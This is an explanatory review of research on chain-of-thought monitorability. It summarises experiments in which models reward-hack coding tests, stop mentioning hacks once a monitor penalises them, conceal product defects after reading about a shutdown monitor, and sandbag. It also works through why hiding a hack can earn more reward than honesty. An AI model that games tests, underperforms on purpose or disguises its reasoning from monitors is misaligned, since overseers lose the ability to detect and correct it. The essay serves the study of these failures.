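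One reader approved of this restraint, citing an earlier safety idea. A few years before, several AI companies had published arguments for rewarding a model's reasoning process and not just its results, so that it would act for reasons people endorse. Then outcome-based RL worked better, so companies used it. The reader expected companies to abandon a rule against optimizing the CoT too, once breaking it became useful enough. One of the paper's authors disputed this history. He said that only a handful of people at Google DeepMind had favoured process rewards for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI had favoured outcome rewards precisely to avoid putting pressure on the CoT.

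**Indirect optimization pressure** is harder to avoid because developers have to train a model's answers to be helpful and harmless, though in principle they could use separate parameters for the reasoning and the answers. Critics of the paper thought this pressure was already considerable. One pointed out that users could get Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question and Gemini to reason in emoji, neither of which helps a model find the right answer.

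Another participant replied that models learn to follow instructions before RL, so some of that behaviour would survive RL, and gave a counterexample. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was likely to keep thinking for more than a minute when told to write only the word "think" 20 times in its reasoning, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training complied easily. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that RL makes the reasoning less like ordinary answers in style, though still related to them.

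**Latent reasoning** requires a deliberate design change. In the most radical version, the model feeds a whole list of activations back into its first layer, instead of a single token as current models do, so it can reason at length without writing anything. A less radical version, recurrent depth, runs some layers several times before each token. Developers can decline to build either, but Korbak called a move away from transformers "probably most worrying", and *on keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a 2025 post about a policy paper, also treats architectures without a CoT as the most concerning route.

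The reason is that latent reasoning removes a model's need to reason in text. If training only makes the text less candid, a transformer still has to use that text as working memory when the task is hard enough. One of the paper's authors said in the online discussion that monitorability would still be worth studying even if developers had trained CoTs directly to look harmless, although he would be less optimistic. Davies and Bearman add that latent reasoning architectures could bring large gains in efficiency and capability, and that companies may hesitate to give up these gains to preserve monitorability unless they know that competitors will do the same.

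Korbak's list of four threats omits the growth in what ordinary transformers can do without a chain of thought. This growth also makes written reasoning less necessary, and it is the factor the capability hypothesis depends on most. A developer could avoid every training mistake on the list, keep the same architecture, and still find that its next model needs to write out less of its reasoning.

### What the authors recommended

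Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in the safety documents that accompany new models, and use those results in decisions about training and release. If a model's scores fell during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version. If a proposed architecture would reduce monitorability, the developer should weigh that loss against the architecture's benefits. A less monitorable model could still be acceptable if its dangerous capabilities were limited enough.

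They asked researchers to find out how to measure monitorability, which kinds of training damage it, and whether models can evade monitors on purpose. Korbak later said that most policies for protecting monitorability involve complicated trade-offs, but that measuring it and using the measurements seemed to have no significant downside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, repeats the call for published evaluations in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and advises developers not to train CoTs to "look nice", other things being equal.

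### The limits they accepted

The researchers recommended CoT monitoring only alongside other safety work, because it misses some misbehaviour. They also expected that future models might realise someone was reading their reasoning. A misaligned model would then have a motive to disguise its reasoning, though it was unclear whether it could do so while solving problems that required complex reasoning.

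When the researchers announced the paper, they described monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for a superintelligent system, even one that still reasoned in English. They hoped that a longer period of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models, practise safety techniques while the problem was easier, and get more useful work out of models that might be misaligned.

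A reader of Lanham's 2022 proposal had raised a problem that would remain even if the reasoning text were perfectly faithful. The reader guessed that when people drive a species to extinction, it is nearly always a side effect of something else they are doing, and that an AI might harm people in the same way, without ever thinking about them. A monitor would then find no harmful intention in the reasoning and would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan. Lanham replied that her proposal was meant for a different danger, models that reason in ways people would reject if they could see the reasoning.

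## What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning text?

Korbak and colleagues based their warning against direct optimization pressure mainly on experiments that Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI published in March 2025. In those experiments, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a newer, unreleased model as it trained on coding tasks. The newer model often found ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

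The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a crude hack in which the model noticed that the tests checked only whether a function reported success, so it wrote one that always returned "true". In a more elaborate hack, the model built an empty imitation of Pandas, a widely used data analysis library, and replaced 19 project files with similar dummies until every test passed. Two types of hack spread to nearly all the training environments, and the researchers had to fix the loopholes by hand.

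A monitor that sees only the model's actions has to work out from the code that a stand-in library does nothing and that there was no good reason for it, though programmers do write such stand-ins for legitimate reasons. The plan was often explicit in the model's reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack", which helps explain why GPT-4o caught so many more hacks when it could read the CoT.

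Baker's team then added GPT-4o's verdict to the reward, so that the model lost points whenever its reasoning looked like cheating. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, this improved the model's results somewhat, but a significant amount of hacking remained, and the model no longer revealed it in the CoT. The researchers thought the small improvement might not be worth losing a working monitor, and advised developers to avoid strong pressure on the CoT until they understood it better, but OpenAI later graded some reasoning by accident.

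### Why hiding pays better than honesty

This result can arise without any intent to deceive. A common form of RL reinforces the attempts at a task that score above average. Suppose that passing the tests adds 1 point and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1 point. On a hard task, an honest attempt might pass only one time in five, for an average score of 0.2. A hack that passes the tests scores 0 if the model mentions it in its reasoning, because the monitor flags it, and 1 if the model doesn't.

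Early in training, the model's reasoning reveals nearly all its hacks, so honest attempts score better and hacking declines. Eventually, the model produces a hack that its reasoning doesn't reveal clearly enough for the monitor to notice. That attempt earns five times the average honest score, and the algorithm reinforces all of it, including the wording of the reasoning. The penalty depends on what the monitor reads, so the model can avoid it by changing either its wording or its behaviour. On a task it can't do honestly, the model loses the reward if it stops hacking, but it can keep the reward by changing its wording, unless it needs the original words to carry out the hack.

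*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports this sequence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to write simple Python programs and could see two of the three tests, so it could hack them by writing code that passed only those two. When the reward included a monitor's verdict, the model hacked less for roughly the first 400 steps of training, then went back to hacking with reasoning that fooled the monitor.

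A good enough monitor can make honesty pay, provided that the model can't find a pattern in its mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give figures for programming problems that their model solved honestly about 35% of the time. Their model wrote no CoT and the monitor judged its output, but the incentive is the same. Code that ran earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3, and the totals they report imply that a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

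$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

If the monitor catches a share $d$ of the hacks and still flags 10% of honest attempts, hacking earns $3.5 - 3d$, which exceeds 1.25 when $d$ is below 75%. If the monitor's errors are random, $d$ stays at 90% however long training lasts. But real monitors miss some kinds of hack, or some descriptions of a hack, more often than others. As a model shifts towards those, $d$ falls, so a monitor that made honesty more rewarding than hacking at the start of training may not do so at the end.

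### Obfuscation in small open models

Baker's team worked with a closed model, but other researchers have since obtained the same result with models that anyone can download. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports it for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces it in two environments, including one in which the model can earn reward only by hacking. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. These still caught most of the hacks after the monitor could no longer recognise them from the text, because the information was still inside the model.

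The most extreme figures come from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method for restoring monitorability on a model that heavily obfuscates its reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained against a monitor, hacked on 86.3% of programming problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other answers, so a flagged answer was less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. The researchers chose this version of the model because it concealed its failures, so the figures illustrate a severe case of obfuscation rather than a typical one.

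Reasoning can score well for legibility and coverage even when training has made it harder to monitor. In the earlier of the two papers, Anwar's team graded their models' reasoning on Emmons and colleagues' scales. Legibility stayed close to 4 whatever the reward. On hard mathematics problems, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the monitor less accurate. The model had learned to write reasoning that looked more complete but revealed less about the answer it would give.

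Obfuscation can also spread to tasks outside the training. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises*, researchers rewarded Qwen3 models for exploiting leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores, and penalised reasoning that mentioned it. They trained the models on three types of task, then tested them on a fourth and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. The models kept exploiting leaked information in the new tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of it. The published curves come from the clearest of four runs. None of the hacks required a CoT, so the experiment tests whether models tend to mention a hack in their reasoning, not whether they could hide one that they had to reason through in writing.

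### When do two rewards conflict?

Some training pressures on the reasoning text seem to do little harm. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues found that two common ones, penalties for long reasoning and for drifting too far from the original model (KL regularisation), had no consistent effect on monitoring once they controlled for accuracy. Penalising a model when a monitor read it correctly did make monitoring worse, as expected.

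In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, 200 steps of training with a length penalty lowered the combined legibility and coverage score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions. On a broader set of exam questions, the score fell less, from 3.96 to 3.87.

In 2026, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that accounts for mixed results like these and lets a developer predict the effect of a reward before training. They assume that the model's reasoning starts out transparent, and they split the total reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, so it shapes the computation the model has to carry out. The CoT reward depends only on the reasoning text, so it shapes the words. The model can keep describing its computation truthfully only if some text both earns a high CoT reward and describes the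 computation that earns a high output reward.

To illustrate each case, suppose the coding agent in the Roman numeral example can't work out the subtraction rule and can pass the tests only by hardcoding the three answers.

If the developer penalises any reasoning that mentions hardcoding, the two rewards are *in conflict*, because an agent that passes the tests by hardcoding can avoid the penalty only by leaving that out of its reasoning. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall.

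If the developer instead rewards the agent for reasoning in capital letters, the two rewards are independent, or *orthogonal* in the framework's terms. The agent can write "THE TESTS USE ONLY THREE NUMERALS, SO I'LL RETURN THOSE VALUES" and earn both, so monitorability should stay the same.

For the rewards to agree, or be *aligned*, the developer has to change the tests as well. Suppose the tests now cover hundreds of numerals, the agent can learn the rule, and the developer rewards each correct step towards it in the reasoning. The agent has to work out the rule to write those steps, and following the same rule is how its program passes the tests. Monitorability should therefore stay the same or improve.

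Whether a CoT reward is harmful therefore depends on the output reward it is combined with. With the larger set of tests, hardcoding would no longer earn reward, so even the penalty for mentioning it would not conflict with the output reward. A developer who finds a conflict can drop the penalty on the reasoning text or close the loophole in the task.

The DeepMind researchers tested their predictions in two environments. In one, a model tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model planted a backdoor in a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They tried different CoT rewards in each. As predicted, monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or in agreement.

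The length penalty in the coin task counted as a conflict because it pushed the model to use abbreviations so short that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. This may explain why length penalties have had such different effects elsewhere. A penalty that only cuts padding leaves the necessary steps in place, but a stricter one starts to remove them.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. Models have a strong tendency to reason transparently, and overcoming it took a lot of pressure. The researchers think this explains some earlier experiments in which a model had an incentive to obfuscate but never learned to.

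Two small environments are limited support for a general rule. The framework is also hard to apply in practice, because to classify a pair of rewards, the developer has to know what kind of computation earns the output reward. If the tests contain a loophole that nobody has noticed, the developer will assume that honest work earns the reward and will classify a penalty on talk of cheating as harmless. The framework is therefore least reliable for unknown hacks, where a monitor is most needed.

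### Training that never grades the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes direct pressure on it, but indirect pressure remains. Korbak and colleagues mention two sources. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may affect how they judge the answer, so training on their judgements can also put pressure on the reasoning. Developers may also use a monitor to find loopholes and patch them between training runs. Over many runs, this could favour models whose hacks the monitor misses, even though no single run rewards hiding them.

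Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, tested a more ordinary kind of indirect pressure, a penalty on the final output alone. In one environment, an 8-billion-parameter model could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer from the script that checked it. When the researchers penalised final outputs that mentioned the script, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. In another environment, a 4-billion-parameter model received the correct answer as a hint. After a penalty on outputs that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but also mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

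One proposed reason the effect spreads is shared parameters. Another is that the output depends on the reasoning, so reasoning that never mentions the script more often leads to an output that doesn't mention it either, and the algorithm reinforces both.

Their third environment is weaker evidence. The model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalised outputs that contained the derivative in expanded form. The expanded form then disappeared from the reasoning too. A reader pointed out that writing the expanded form was the only "bad behaviour" here, so the model had stopped misbehaving and had nothing to hide. One of the researchers agreed that the reasoning had changed a lot but showed no obfuscation.

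*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports that the effect of output penalties also carries over to new tasks. One model was trained only to keep leaked information out of its final summaries. In its reasoning on a new task, it feigned uncertainty about basic first aid for burns, and it then recommended the essential oils the user believed in.

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, Yan and Hewitt (2026) did not penalise any form of disclosure in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the task. One reward was for exceeding the prompt's word limit, another was for preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's where human raters had found them equally good, and a third was for code that passed some tests but failed others. By the end of training, the models showed the wrongly rewarded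 behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases.

The models had no incentive either to hide what they were doing or to mention it. Some reasoned about how to stay within the word limit in the prompt, then wrote responses three times longer than it. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mainly reasons about what is in its prompt, while training changes what it does. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions, the monitor did no better on average. A stronger monitor helped only a little, because most of the reasoning contained no evidence for it to detect.

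This experiment shows that RL can teach a model a new bad habit that never appears in its reasoning. It doesn't quite show that monitorability fell, because the models hardly hacked before training and there was no earlier detection rate to compare with. All three habits are also simple enough to need no written planning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* provides clearer evidence of a decline. In two of its three main environments, monitor accuracy dropped sharply when the model was trained on the task reward alone. In one of these, the grader accepted any negative number as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the model learned to write sensible working and then give a negative number anyway.

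The DeepMind framework doesn't predict these failures, because there was no CoT reward for the output reward to conflict with. It mainly addresses cases where the model does the important computation in the text, and writing down a negative number takes very little computation.

### What a model has read about monitoring

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the training involves no reward. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels first trained eight models on documents that led them to conceal known product defects from customers. They made two versions of each model, training one on more documents of the same kind and the other on documents about a monitor that checks the CoT for such concealment and has offending models shut down. Neither version was trained on examples of reasoning.

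All eight models concealed more defects without detection after reading about the monitor. In gpt-oss-120b, deception as a whole fell from 46.4% to 37.7% of responses, but undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. With reasoning switched off, the version that had read about the monitor deceived customers only 16.6% of the time, so the reasoning text was still helping it to deceive.

The effect was smaller when the task required more reasoning. In a second experiment, the models had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials. For gpt-oss-120b, the monitor's detection rate fell by 7.4% on the turns where the model tried to steal them and by 22.5% on the other turns, where it had previously mentioned the theft without needing to.

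It isn't clear that the model reasons about the monitor and decides to evade it. Haskins and colleagues say that it may just have learned to avoid certain topics. A reader suggested that the model had instructions not to disclose internal information to outsiders, and applied them to its CoT because it now believed outsiders could read it. The monitor misses the deception in either case. The documents were also far more concentrated than anything a model would see in ordinary pretraining, so the experiment shows that such text can have this effect but doesn't show that it already has.

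### Fixed size, different training

None of these training runs changed the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters can give a monitor useful evidence or almost none, depending on what the developer rewards, so monitorability can collapse without any growth in scale, as the choice hypothesis predicts. Some of Yan and Hewitt's coding runs even used the same reward and differed only in the random seed. Some of these runs produced reasoning with a draft of the code that the monitor could check, while in others the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

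Developers can choose not to grade the reasoning, but they can't be sure that every reward on outputs is free of loopholes.

A model's capability may also affect how much pressure it takes to make its reasoning harder to monitor. Haskins and colleagues tested eight models and found that those better at following instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it in the third person, also tended to become harder to catch after reading about the monitor (a correlation of 0.80). If this ability, called CoT controllability, rises with general capability, the same training mistake will do more damage in a stronger model.

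## How do model size, thinking time and ordinary reinforcement learning affect monitorability?

Under the choice hypothesis, models should stay about as monitorable as before if their developer never grades the reasoning text and closes every loophole it can find. These precautions would not be enough under the capability hypothesis. Most of the evidence published up to mid-2026 favours the choice hypothesis, but much of it comes from tests of whether models mention harmless influences on their answers. Mentioning such influences is not quite the same as revealing misbehaviour.

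### Hints that change the answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its CoT 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Outcome-based RL raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). When RL taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

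Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hint in 40% to 90% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of this variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ mentioned the hint in 56% of these cases and OLMo 3.1 in 81%.

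More capable models did not do worse either. In Young's data, the six models most accurate without hints mentioned the hints 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. That counts against the capability hypothesis, though the 12 models came from nine developers and differ in many ways besides capability.

The absolute scores are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Scores also depend on the method of judging. When Young replaced a single AI judge with keyword matching backed by a panel of three models, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68% to 99%, moving it from seventh place to first.

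*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a CoT is not necessarily unfaithful because it fails to mention a hint. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A CoT that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

Further experiments tested whether CoTs that never mentioned the hint still affected the answer. In one, the model received the original question without the hint, along with the CoT it had written when it could see the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning, and the reasoning had shaped the answer rather than just being made up afterwards.

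They also had each model answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ CoTs would mention the hint. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 attempts when the hint was a professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for the smaller models when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

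A monitor usually has one CoT to read, however. If the model mentioned the hint with the same probability $p$ on every attempt and every question, then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{16} = 0.9$$

gives a $p$ of only about 13%. A monitor reading a single attempt would miss the hint seven times in eight. Zaman and Srivastava's reply is a good defence of the reasoning against the charge that it is mere rationalization, but it is much less reassuring about monitoring. Their automated judge was also poor at spotting mentions of the hint. It found only 31% of them, although the results of their other tests held up when they excluded every CoT that contained words from the hint.

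### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. An omission hurts monitoring when the monitor can't fill it in, for example when the model used a hint and nothing in its reasoning suggests that it did.

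For *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. *Intervention* evaluations extend the hint test. The researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask a monitor to find the cause in the CoT. *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In *outcome-property* evaluations, the output itself shows what the model did. For example, if a model passes the tests on a coding task that is impossible without cheating, the monitor has to recognise the cheating from the reasoning.

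Only the outcome-property evaluations directly test whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. The others mostly test how well the model reports influences and intermediate steps, and it might report the steps of a proof more readily than a plan to cheat.

OpenAI's score is called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it leaves alone):

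$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 200 runs. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, for a true positive rate of 0.8, and wrongly flags 15 of the 150 honest runs, for a true negative rate of 0.9. The score is the product of these rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything classifies 75% of these runs correctly but scores 0, as does one that flags everything. One that flags runs at random has an expected score of at most 0.25. A monitor that catches every cheat and wrongly flags 28% of the honest runs also scores 0.72, so the score doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes.

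Hints complicate scoring because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, then by Bürger and colleagues' ratio $R$, the hint influenced at least 75% of the hinted answers the model gave. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets the maximum true-positive score if it flags at least 75% of all those answers. Questions on which the hint has no effect can't be scored. Two models that respond to different hints are therefore tested on partly different questions, and small differences between their scores mean little.

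### More time to think

Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they think before answering. OpenAI found that models with longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor. Changing this setting leaves the model's parameters and training the same, so it allows a cleaner comparison than testing different models.

Across models, a longer CoT does not reliably indicate better monitorability. In Young's test, gpt-oss-120b wrote a median of 951 tokens and mentioned 85% of the hints that changed its answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote four times as much and mentioned 57%. In Anthropic's hint study, the CoTs that failed to mention the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. A model can evidently use the extra text to justify an answer it got elsewhere.

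Monitors can also get more text by having the model answer follow-up questions after it has finished. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while leaving their original reasoning in the context. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had thought only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the new CoT rather than the new answer, which suggests that models reveal less in their answers to users than in their reasoning.

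*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests three methods of rewarding shorter reasoning. Faithfulness, measured by whether the CoT predicts the model's answers to related questions, mostly fell, mainly because the models answered less consistently rather than because the text lost information. Monitorability was largely preserved, because the shortened CoTs mentioned biasing influences about as often as the originals. Where it did fall, the loss depended on how much the training had shortened the text relative to the original model's, not on its final length.

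### Small models that think longer

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. OpenAI pretrained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, then trained them all with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several thinking settings and compared monitorability between models with the same average score on standard tests. This comparison is close to one that a commentator on Lanham and colleagues' study had proposed.

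At equal capability, a small model that thought for longer was generally easier to monitor than a large one that thought briefly. A developer planning to run a large model at a low reasoning setting could therefore let a smaller one think for longer instead. The developer would lose a little capability and pay for more computation to run the model, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Answers might also take longer to arrive.

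The trade-off gives developers a choice, but it doesn't show that size itself makes the reasoning less revealing. A small model can match a large one only by thinking longer, and longer thinking improves monitorability on its own. OpenAI also trained each model only once. The medium-sized model deviated noticeably from the trend across the others, so chance differences between training runs may be large enough to affect the results.

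*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests whether models follow their own written steps, using tasks with a controllable number of sequential steps. With four or more steps, no model of up to 14 billion parameters could do the task internally, and larger models followed changes to their written steps more consistently than smaller ones. The largest reached the top of the reliance scale, so the experiment can't show whether reliance will fall once models can do such tasks internally.

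The capability hypothesis predicts that fall. The same paper cites the MonitorBench benchmark, on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. To reconcile the results, the paper proposes that the effect of size depends on how hard the task is for the model.

### Reinforcement learning on right answers

Outcome-based RL could make reasoning harder to monitor even if training doesn't reward hiding it. The text might drift at random, or the model might learn to skip lines of thought that tend to end badly. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that RL at its current scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but did not rule out that much larger runs might.

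One evaluation did seem to show a decline. Researchers encouraged the model to give wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and tested whether a monitor could tell. The monitor's score dropped late in one run, which Guan and colleagues traced to noise. By that stage, the encouragement hardly affected the model. But the researchers had sampled only 30 answers with it and 30 without it for each question, so by chance it appeared to work on about half of the questions where it had no effect. The monitor was then scored lower for failing to find sandbagging that had not taken place.

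To address an apparent decline in the score, OpenAI used 60% of the samples to choose questions with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, too few questions passed the first stage for OpenAI to report a score. The apparent decline disappeared, but the results don't show that monitorability was stable, because a monitor has nothing to detect once the model stops sandbagging.

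In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined the early gains more closely in two small models: a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, and varied the type of problem. This table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

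| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains in the early column are somewhat inflated because they use the best score within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the starting point. The differences between types of training data are more informative. For example, training Qwen3 on science problems made it slightly less monitorable on science tests and much less monitorable on code and sandbagging tests.

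Instruction-following problems, which ask the model to satisfy explicit constraints on its answer, worked best, and adding them after the other types also helped. Qwen3's peak score was 0.54 after training on the other three types together and 0.64 with a further round of instruction-following problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak was 0.42 without that round and 0.57 with it.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability and capability are separate properties. Task performance kept improving in most of the runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model became more monitorable after instruction-following training while getting substantially worse at its tasks. For models of this size, the separation favours the choice hypothesis, since developers could change monitorability through the training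 data without intervening directly on the reasoning text. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, which can do far more without writing anything down.

In another comparison, they raised the maximum response length during RL from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suspect that the extra room encouraged rambling. Allowing longer responses during training evidently has a different effect from letting a trained model think for longer. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Average monitorability was 0.21 after training on problems the model rarely solved, against 0.39 after training on easy ones.

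The models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. This seems to contradict the argument that hard tasks force a model to reveal its reasoning, but the monitor was mostly looking for the influence of a hint. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning, however hard the problem is, and it has more reason to copy when it can't solve the problem.

The gains may not have come from answers depending more on the reasoning. As scores rose, the models' answers became less varied. Attention to the prompt increased in both the reasoning and the answers, while the answers' attention to the reasoning tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model mentions the hint because it tracks the prompt closely, although its answer doesn't depend on what it wrote. To check for this, they altered the conclusion at the end of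 the reasoning and looked at whether the final answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with g-mean² for Qwen3, but the agreement varied by subject for the smaller model.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares models from several companies and reaches a more favourable conclusion about RL. RL-based reasoning training, rather than size, was the strongest predictor of whether a model's answers depended on its written steps. Answers from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model depended on those steps more than answers from its 685-billion-parameter V3.2 did. The RL-trained models were also more easily swayed by users' opinions, so a closer link between text and answer is not purely a gain. The comparison relies on labels for how each company trained its models, which outsiders can't always check.

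### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also stop making sense when training involves no reward. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to imitate worked solutions to artificial arithmetic problems. Every training solution was valid and had no unnecessary steps. The problems state how each quantity depends on the others, so a program can check whether each written step uses the right quantities.

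In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To count a manatee's organs, the model has to add the number of salivary glands to the number of another kind of organ. If it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it gets the same total from a step that makes no sense. The checker would mark this solution invalid even though the answer is correct.

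The training problems needed up to 15 operations. At 15, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid solution. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, where the model still answered 58% of problems correctly. In slightly more than half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations, a reader could find an error only by going back to the problem. Nearly all of these solutions used the wrong quantities in some step. Training for twice as long made no difference.

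The researchers then deliberately damaged the training solutions, and the results suggest that unreadable text can support useful computation. In one version, they scrambled the words and symbols in the first 10% of each solution's sentences. The resulting model never wrote a valid solution, yet its answers were as accurate as the original model's, even on problems longer than those in training. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any working.

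These models have 124 million parameters and were trained only on this task, so the percentages won't carry over to frontier systems. Invalid reasoning can also be faithful. If a model really did add the number of manatees, it has described its mistake accurately. But these results give developers who test a monitor on tasks like those in training a reason to repeat the test on harder ones.

### How well can models control their reasoning text?

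So far, none of the models had a reason to keep the monitor from understanding them. A future model that did would also need enough control over its CoT to disguise it while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test of this ability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing test of science, general knowledge, coding or tool use with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a particular word to every sentence.

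The score, which is the share of CoTs that obey the instruction, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models usually understood the instruction. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised scores on the instructions used for the optimisation but helped little with new ones.

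In two families of open-weight models, larger models had more control over their chains of thought, although the gains shrank as size increased. Control fell with longer thinking and over the course of RL. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on mathematics with RL, the control score fell more than tenfold.

This gives some support to each hypothesis. If larger models can control their reasoning better, the capability hypothesis has a mechanism that doesn't depend on bad training. But the OLMo result suggests that ordinary RL can more than offset this advantage. A plausible reason is that RL on mathematics doesn't reward models for following style instructions, so they become less likely to follow them. If so, RL on a different mix of tasks might preserve or even strengthen control. The instruction-following problems that made Xiong and colleagues' models more monitorable are an obvious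 candidate, and it would be useful for developers who train on them to measure both control and monitorability.

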